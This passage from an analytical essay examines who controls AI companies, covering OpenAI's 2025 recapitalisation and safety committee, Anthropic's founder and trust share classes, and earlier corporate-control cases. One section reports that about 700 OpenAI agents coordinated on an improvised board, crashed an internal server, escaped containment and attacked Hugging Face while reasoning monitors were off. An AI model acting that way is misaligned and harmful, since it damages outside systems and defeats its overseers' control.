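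The attorneys general succeeded where the directors had failed in 2023, probably in part because staff resignations could not have produced a Statement of No Objection. The officials also had leverage because OpenAI needed their agreement by the end of 2025 to collect SoftBank's full investment. OpenAI, for its part, could threaten to leave California. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed doing so, though the company said it had no plans to go. The final agreement with Bonta commits OpenAI to keeping both headquarters in the state.

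### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalisation, a reorganisation of who owns which shares, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC. Two documents record the conditions: Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are these:

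- The Foundation holds a special class of share, Class N, which lets it alone appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that vote for directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
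- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has an approval right over the company's safety decisions. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a cut in its Class N rights.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with the old one and with OpenAI's first proposal. The table summarizes that comparison.

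| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mission outranks profit | All decisions | None | Safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Same as any minority shareholder | Appoints directors, approves safety decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to those same powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
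| Attorneys general | Supervised the nonprofit's control of the business | Had almost no say over the business | Supervise the Foundation's powers and 20 commitments |

The Foundation's Class N shares give it the exclusive power to appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove them, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26 per cent stake means that removing a director without its support would take about 90 per cent of the other shareholders' votes. Microsoft, which held roughly 27 per cent at closing, could block a removal by siding with the Foundation. The Foundation would also choose any replacement, so investors could remove a director but couldn't install their own. Its protection against removals will weaken if new share issues dilute its stake.

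Whether the nonprofit gained by exchanging its old claim for a 26 per cent stake depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. If the caps had limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total, a payout of $3 trillion would have given the nonprofit $2 trillion under the old rules, compared with $780 billion from the stake. A payout of $1 trillion would have given it very little under the old rules, compared with $260 billion from the stake. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim on extraordinary profits for a much larger share of ordinary ones. OpenAI never disclosed the caps in full, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

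The warrant returns part of the upside by giving the Foundation a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it will make the Foundation favour speed. It could also encourage risk-taking. For example, a cautious plan might be certain to multiply the share price by eight, while a reckless one had an even chance of multiplying it by sixteen or reducing it to nothing. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under both plans, but the warrant would pay only if the reckless plan succeeded. The effect should be limited because the directors wouldn't receive the money themselves and aren't allowed to consider it in safety decisions.

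At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares ($140.2 billion) and rights to shares ($26.8 billion), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it America's largest charity by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had received most of its wealth only in October. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

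### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members, including Altman, are also directors of the company. When the Foundation decides whether to reappoint or remove the company's directors, those nine are therefore deciding about themselves. Means's railroad managers were in much the same position. OpenAI explains in *Our structure* that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. Sharing directors should narrow the information gap, but OpenAI's reasoning assumes that the mission and commercial success rarely conflict, and the Foundation exists for the cases in which they do.

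Two directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The agreements entitle the committee's chair to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive whatever its directors receive, plus any further information they get about safety. Christiano, who also sits on the committee, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The California agreement guarantees only the chair access to the company's board, so it doesn't protect Christiano's observer seat. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he still advises the US government's AI testing centre but takes no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluation.

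Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline, but perhaps not in the way the California agreement intended. The agreement called for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" off the company's board. Instead, OpenAI kept its existing directors in place and added a newcomer, two months after adding the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year, accepts that the appointment met the minimum, and the Delaware terms require only two separate directors. Christiano was probably a better choice for the committee than an existing director, since he knows far more about AI risk than a typical director, but his appointment did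 not reduce the overlap between the two boards.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also lists personal stakes that Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the settlement. Such stakes are not improper if directors disclose them and stay out of the decision, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell whom a director is serving.

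### How the safety committee has used its power

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is some evidence against this. He said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. He was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's executives could easily have contradicted him. Nobody has published which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

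The most serious test of the nonprofit so far was an attack on Hugging Face, not a release. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part, and Not For Private Gain (2026) traces the decisions that led to it. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber testing three days later. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on those tests.

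A power to halt releases would have come too late to prevent any of this. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The company has said the committee will oversee the investigation. The contract that sets out the approval right is secret, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security".

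Part-time directors can't oversee thousands of employees without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired grantmakers. By September 2026, the Foundation still had no chief executive. This is a choice, because under the California agreement the company must lend the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. But most members of that board also run the company, which would lose any safety engineers it lent. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

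The attorneys general can step in if the Foundation neglects its duties, and California has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. They also know more than the public, because OpenAI's executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Because the public knows less, it's hard for outsiders to judge how closely the attorneys general are watching.

### What the court decided about the charity

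On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late on his two remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. She said she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" because there was enough evidence to support the finding (Fortune).

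The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's report on the verdict form. They didn't decide whether anyone had broken a promise to the public or whether Microsoft had helped. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI won the case completely, but neither the ruling nor the agreements with the attorneys general show that the restructuring was lawful or fair to the charity. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he agreed not to object, and he reserved his rights in case it proves wrong.

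### Whether this is amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) for the way public companies lose their social commitments even when most of their shareholders support those commitments. Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to make it more profitable by polluting offers $105. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $500 by selling. She would give up $2,000 to prevent the pollution if it were up to her, but the chance that her shares decide the outcome is perhaps one in a thousand, so refusing to sell is worth only about $2 to her. She sells, and so does everyone like her. If the shareholders voted on the pollution instead, both the $500 and the pollution would depend on the result, so she would compare $500 with $2,000 and vote against it.

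Directors who expect a takeover bid may start polluting first to keep their jobs, and others pollute because they believe the law obliges them to maximise profit. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist these pressures by writing a social commitment into the company's charter or by giving control to a charitable foundation's board. OpenAI had done a version of both.

The Harvard Law Review's chapter suggests that OpenAI drifted anyway, under pressure from its superstakeholders (the staff and Microsoft), without scattered shareholders or a hostile bidder. The chapter predicts that a public benefit corporation would do no better.

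The record since then supports part of this prediction. The nonprofit no longer manages the business or has a claim on profits above the caps, and the mission no longer outranks profit in decisions such as lobbying and pricing. Microsoft's licence now covers AGI. OpenAI has also published a second safety framework to comply with California's AI law. Not For Private Gain calls this framework a "watered-down" version of the first. OpenAI could face penalties for breaking the weaker framework, while the stronger one remains largely voluntary.

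Drift is supposed to run one way, but in May 2025 it partly reversed. Neither version of the theory gives much of a role to a public official who has a veto but owns no shares. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She also said it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but still considers it contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

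Both judgements can be right because they use different starting points. The December 2024 plan was the company's own opening offer, so nearly any concession looks generous beside it. Compared with the 2019 rules, the nonprofit lost a great deal on paper. It may have lost less relative to what the old board could actually do in November 2023, and it gained officials who can enforce its rights in court. The outcome is probably best described as a negotiated compromise that stopped the nonprofit's loss of power partway, though the people who now exercise its powers are less independent of the company than the 2023 directors were.

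A stock market listing will test the arrangement again. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a listing by July 2026, and Not For Private Gain cites reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition of more than 50 groups that has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure. They say OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public.

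Class N shares should block the takeover that Hart and Zingales feared, since a bidder who bought every ordinary share still couldn't appoint a director. The shares are separate from the Foundation's 26 per cent financial stake, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. Selling would free it from any interest in the share price, but would also make it easier for other shareholders to assemble the two-thirds of votes needed to remove directors. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board also decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and it would presumably have to notify the attorney general 21 days beforehand.

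## Founder control written into the share structure

The OpenAI Foundation keeps its power over OpenAI's directors through a special class of share, and founders can use the same device to keep power for themselves. An executive whose only protection is being hard to replace still needs the board to believe it, but a founder with most of the votes can replace the board. This legal entrenchment works even if the staff dislike the founder, and outside shareholders can't overcome it by buying more shares.

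Most companies with such a structure give the founder's shares ten votes each and everyone else's one. If a founder owns a fraction m of the company and each of those shares carries k votes, the founder's part of the total vote is

km ÷ (km + 1 − m)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder who owns one-eleventh of the company (9.1 per cent) has half the votes. Selling or giving away shares reduces that control, and a founder who went down to 5 per cent would have about 34 per cent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg faced this problem in 2016, when he planned to give away nearly all his Facebook shares and still run the company. Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares that he could donate, then dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a shareholders' lawsuit over it was due to go to trial.

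### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing a class of shares with extra votes for them, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. By September it was asking its existing shareholders to approve one, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data company, has a share class that keeps its three founders at just under half of the votes, while Anthropic's founders have slightly more than half.

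Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. Three of them carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
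| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Investors still bought the shares, which went on sale at $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Nobody knows what they would have paid for shares with more power, so these prices don't prove that the structure costs investors nothing.

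Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Their Class N shares have no votes and convert to voting Class A shares only if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

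Those suppliers can also put pressure on Anthropic through their contracts, which specify when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner stresses that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them this way. Anthropic is also less exposed to such pressure than it was, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and private sale, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from 30 September.

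*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the Founder LLC as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

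A majority of the members decides how to vote the Class F share, so at present four people have to agree. If they can't, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If the group shrank to three, any two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the votes. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who now need two other members to agree with them, could then do this on their own if both were still in the group.

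### How much the founders own

Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares overall. The founders therefore own about 10 per cent of the company, but the Class F share alone gives them just over half of the general vote.

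The founders can also vote their Class A shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting shares, so the founders' tenth of the company is at least 15 per cent of Class A. That gives them another 7 per cent of the general vote, for a total of at least 57 per cent.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. That would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company, and the Class F share would still carry 50.1 per cent of the votes. With ordinary ten-vote shares, 2 per cent of the company would give them about 17 per cent of the votes. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 per cent and keep a say over the controlling vote.

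This looks alarming under Jensen and Meckling's theory. At the price on 20 November, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. A bad decision that destroyed a tenth of that value would cost the founders a combined $15 billion before the gifts and $3 billion afterwards, and other shareholders would bear the rest.

For the mission, however, a smaller stake may be an advantage. A $10 billion rise in the company's value now makes each founder about $140 million richer. After the gifts, the same rise would make each about $28 million richer, so each would lose less personally by delaying a profitable model. The pledges should weaken the founders' financial incentive to pursue growth, provided they carry them out while they still run the company.

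### The trust before the listing

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust's Class T shares would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain important board actions.

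Sceptics soon suggested that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders did not know how large a majority of shareholders could use the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter describe. Some feared that Amazon and Google might count towards that majority, or that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach it, install managers who cared only about profit and sell after the price rose. Others replied that investors should have some check on trustees who choose their own successors, and preferred a threshold that required many independent shareholders to agree.

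The delay in appointing a majority of the board mattered more in practice. On the schedule reported in 2024, the trust would have had the right to elect a majority by that November. Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Five weeks later, Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, stepped down.

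The board then had three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had still not filled the empty seat in early October. For more than four months, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on most matters before a board that the trust was supposed to control. The trustees could have ended this at any time by appointing another director.

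Outsiders struggled even to tell which directors the trust had appointed. Anthropic's announcement that Chris Liddell was joining the board in February 2026 didn't mention the trust, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen him. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first thought so too, but then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as the trust's appointee.

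The trust therefore had legal powers before 2026, but it used them late and let them lapse for a while. This fits the earlier prediction that people with no stake in the result have little reason to act promptly. The trustees also had less AI expertise by then. Kingston noted in mid-2026 that the remaining three knew more about foreign policy and economics than about AI systems escaping human control. A fourth, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October, which leaves one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

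### What the founders and the trust can each block

Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. A trustee normally loses the seat only if the other trustees decline to renew the term, and shareholders have no part in that decision.

The trustees don't run the company either. Popular AI reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. On its page about the trust, Anthropic says it expects the trustees to focus on extreme events. They could, for example, give managers reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed first. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, though presumably only through its directors.

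The founders and the trust can each block a sale of Anthropic or a change to its stated purpose. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter generally needs approval from the board and then from shareholders. The trust's four directors can refuse to propose either one if they vote together, and the founders can vote down any proposal that reaches shareholders.

The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. Zinner reports that one of its four seats needs an additional approval. If a candidate for that seat failed to get it, the trust could have only three directors to the founders' three, as it did in the summer of 2026.

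Ending the trust's power is harder than outvoting it. Before the listing, the charter allowed Anthropic to turn the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several other classes agreed, and loops concluded that any way around the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Stokel-Walker calls changes to the new structure "wickedly tricky" because several parties have to agree, while Mowshowitz reads it as now requiring only the founders and the employees to agree.

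If he is right, the Class F share protects the trustees from the investors' kill switch but puts the founders in the best position to override the trustees, with only the employees in the way.

Employees may not be much of an obstacle, because those who hold shares can lose a lot from a delayed release. But Class E shares would let staff who trusted the trustees more than the founders say so by voting, without having to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did to get their way in 2023. Hirschman thought voice without exit was weak when managers could ignore it, but here the founders would need employees' votes.

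### Meta and SpaceX

| | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceX, which owns xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has control | Seven co-founders jointly | Mark Zuckerberg | Elon Musk |
| Part of the general vote | At least 57% | About 61% | About 82% |
| Part of the company owned | About 10% | About 13% | Roughly 40% |
| Directors the controller can elect | Three of seven | All | All |
| Guardian body | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None |
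| What would end the control | Fewer than three founders left in the LLC for 90 days | Selling or giving away much of his ten-vote stock | Selling or giving away much of his stock |

Meta's figures come from its 2025 proxy statement, and the SpaceX ownership figure comes from press estimates. Every year some Meta shareholders propose giving each share one vote. The proposal usually gets about a quarter of the votes, which is around two-thirds of those Zuckerberg doesn't control, but it fails every time because he holds 61 per cent of the votes.

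Meta's outside shareholders had a concrete grievance. The company agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, an issue on which it had resisted activist shareholders for years, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A company with ordinary voting might have made the same mistakes, but its shareholders could have voted out the directors who ignored their concerns.

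Musk has a much larger financial stake than the Anthropic founders, so he bears more of the cost of his own errors. His legal position is also stronger. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies bar shareholders from suing directors on the company's behalf unless they hold a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3 per cent. If SpaceX set the maximum, at the $1.75 trillion valuation it sought, plaintiffs would need $52.5 billion of its shares, so very few could sue.

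### Whether entrenchment lowers a company's value

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) studied 1980 data on 371 of the Fortune 500 companies. They compared the percentage of shares that directors owned with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets. Q rose as directors' ownership increased from zero to 5 per cent, fell between 5 and 25 per cent, and rose slightly after that. The researchers explained the dip by noting that shares give managers a reason to raise the company's value, but also votes that protect their jobs. In the middle range, the protection seems to outweigh the incentive.

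With ordinary shares, a manager who wants more votes has to own more of the company. Multi-class shares remove that requirement, so Anthropic's founders have the security of majority owners but the financial incentives of people who own a tenth of the company, or a fiftieth after their gifts.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) looked at 24 provisions that protect managers by weakening shareholders' rights, and counted how many each of about 1,500 American companies had in the 1990s. An investor who bought the companies with the fewest provisions and sold short those with the most would have earned an extra 8.5 per cent a year. The companies with the fewest provisions were also worth more, made higher profits and bought fewer other companies.

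Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009) found that six of the provisions accounted for the result. Four limit what a majority of shareholders can do: staggered boards, where shareholders elect only some directors each year; limits on changing the bylaws; and supermajority requirements for mergers and for charter changes. The other two make a takeover more expensive: poison pills, which dilute a hostile bidder's stake, and golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Each additional provision was associated with a lower company value.

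Later work cast doubt on whether the provisions *caused* the low values:

- Lehn, Patro and Zhao (2007) found that companies with many provisions in the 1990s already had low valuations in the early 1980s, before most of these defences became common. Managers of weak companies may simply have had more reason to fear a takeover.
- Johnson, Moorman and Sorescu (2009) compared companies with others in the same narrowly defined industry, and the extra return vanished.
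- Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013) found that the link with returns disappeared after 2001. They suggest that investors had learned to price bad governance, which would also explain why the link with company value remained.

We can't learn much directly about Anthropic or Meta from either index, because both studies left out companies with more than one class of share. A founder with most of the votes can block a hostile takeover without a poison pill.

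Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) found that multi-class companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the company and less when insiders held more of the votes. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found some of the likely reasons. As the gap between insiders' votes and ownership widened, chief executives were paid more and their acquisitions were more likely to lose money for shareholders. These results are the closest to the AI cases, although founders who expect to disagree with investors might be the ones who insist on more votes.

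Data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, suggest the opposite. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

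That should make investors less nervous about buying such shares, but it is weak evidence that the shares themselves help, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms, and a few enormous successes can raise an average. Three years is also too short to detect the problem critics expect. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018) found that multi-class companies start with higher valuations than similar single-class ones and lose that advantage within roughly six to nine years of listing.

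### Founder control or an expiry date

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani make the best-known case for founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may see value in a plan that others don't yet understand and can't verify, so investors who could dismiss the founder might do so honestly and still be wrong. Henry Ford, one of their examples, fell out with the backers of his early car companies because they wanted cars to sell and he wanted to keep improving the design. He had his great success only after he left them. Investors who believe in a founder can reasonably agree to give up the power to interrupt the founder's plan. If the plan works, everyone profits in proportion to their shares.

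That argument defends founder control as a way to protect an unusually profitable vision. A similar defence of Anthropic's structure would have to replace the vision with an unusually costly commitment, such as refusing to release a dangerous model. Investors would then be right about the cost, and the founders' votes would serve to stop them acting on it. Voting control has withstood investor pressure elsewhere. The family that controls The New York Times elects most of its board through a special class of share. In 2007 holders of 42 per cent of the ordinary shares withheld their votes from the company's directors in a campaign against that structure, but it stayed in place.

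Shareholders whose voting control protects a company from outside pressure can still sell that control. The Bancroft family controlled about 64 per cent of the votes at Dow Jones, which published The Wall Street Journal, and valued the paper's independence. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch offered $60 a share for stock that had been trading at about $36, and enough of the family accepted. Anthropic's founders could not sell the company alone, since the trust's directors would have to agree to a merger.

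Founders can also change their minds without any offer. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had a majority of the votes at Google's parent company when Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in 2025. Under founder control, a commitment lasts only as long as the founders want to keep it.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that control through dual-class stock should expire. A founder who was the best leader at the start may not be the best twenty or fifty years later, because technologies change and people age. At 93, Sumner Redstone still controlled about 80 per cent of the votes at the media company Viacom, despite serious doubts about his mental capacity.

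Founders won't usually end the arrangement themselves. Suppose switching to one share, one vote would raise a company's value from $100 billion to $105 billion. A controller with 10 per cent would gain $500 million from the change and would refuse it if control were worth more than that to them. A controller with 2 per cent would gain only $100 million. Controllers who own less of the company are therefore less likely to give up control that harms it.

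Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special voting rights lapse after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, has asked stock exchanges to require a seven-year limit.

Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It can lapse only after five of the seven founders leave, and some of them are in their thirties, so it could still be in force in the 2050s. Jesse Fried, discussing OpenAI, told Fortune that a governance arrangement "has to work for the long term" and that one has to imagine less congenial successors. The founders themselves could also become less congenial over time.

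The usual objection to an expiry date is that it would expose the mission to investors. This objection is weaker at Anthropic than at most companies because the Class T share doesn't expire, so even without the founders' votes, investors could elect only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have gone. The main risk would be that investors might again gather a supermajority large enough to change the trust, so an expiry date would be safe only if the trust's protection became stronger at the same time.

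### Dismissing a founder who abandons the mission

Zuckerberg has the final say over who runs Meta. The directors could vote to remove him as chief executive, but he could then vote them off the board. He wrote in 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward, and a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Investors and outside developers could object to either position but had no vote that could change it.

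The same is true of Musk. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, and a public purpose gives outsiders little protection when the controlling owner can remove it. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for betraying its mission.

Anthropic's trust can legally remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, because its four directors are a majority of the board. The founders could keep him on the board, because their share lets them elect three directors, but they couldn't replace the trust's four. If Amodei alone abandoned the mission and the other six founders objected, removing him would probably work. They would have no reason to use their votes or their influence with the staff on his behalf, and several of them could run the company.

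It would be much harder if the founders changed course together, or sincerely disagreed with the trustees about what the mission required. The seven have worked together since before they left OpenAI, so they might well stay united. The trustees would then face founders with most of the general vote, the loyalty of many employees and perhaps, with those employees, the legal power to overrule the trust. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 even though they faced no such legal threat.

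Delaware lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty if together they own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's November price, $2 million is about 22,500 shares, so the listing gave thousands of investors a right that few had before. Judges would still rarely overrule the directors, and even if they found a breach, they would be unlikely to choose a new chief executive.

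Much therefore depends on the trustees' character. Kevin Frazier called their selection "a gamble of sorts" and told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence. Of the four current trustees, only the chair, Neil Shah, was in that first group. The others joined after sitting trustees had taken over choosing new members. But nobody will know whether the four are willing to overrule the founders until they try.

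## When formal owners prevail

The people with the legal right to decide sometimes win. John D. Rockefeller Jr. removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, and Unilever transferred Ben & Jerry's Israeli business despite objections from Ben & Jerry's directors. Such outcomes are probably more common than the famous cases suggest, because an owner who refuses a request rarely makes the news. Since 2021, disputes or departures at four other AI companies have tested who was in charge, and at three of them whoever had legal control kept it.

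### Google refuses DeepMind's request

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and for several years DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more independence. Google ended the talks in April 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, says the founders had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control the AI they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind.

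The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but DeepMind's public statement fits their account. In it, the company confirmed that it had explored "different structures" within Alphabet, Google's parent, and did not deny that the talks had failed.

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google covered the loss. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that DeepMind's breakthroughs might not have been possible without such a rich parent. DeepMind's researchers could easily have found jobs individually, but to leave together as a laboratory they would have needed a backer willing to lose perhaps half a billion pounds a year.

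Google also had an easier task than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Google only had to say no for DeepMind to carry on as before, whereas OpenAI's directors needed hundreds of people to accept a change.

Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind but never made clear who sat on it. The Economist reported in 2019 that this board would own any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. After the talks ended, a different body, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, was to oversee DeepMind's work on ethical questions.

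DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stayed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put him in charge of both. So an executive can lose an argument about legal structure and still gain influence inside the company, though that influence has limits. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's 2026 account, describes sending Hassabis a proposal while Google was considering a contract with the Pentagon. According to the account, Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, nothing had come of it when Google signed, and the contract did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This is one person's version, and it doesn't establish whether Hassabis opposed the deal. Still, Google did not give way to its staff in 2026, as it had over Project Maven in 2018.

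### Stability AI's founder had the votes but not the cash

Investors in Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried to remove its founder and chief executive and failed. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, reported that he later resigned after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures. His resignation may therefore not be the victory for investors that it first appears to be.

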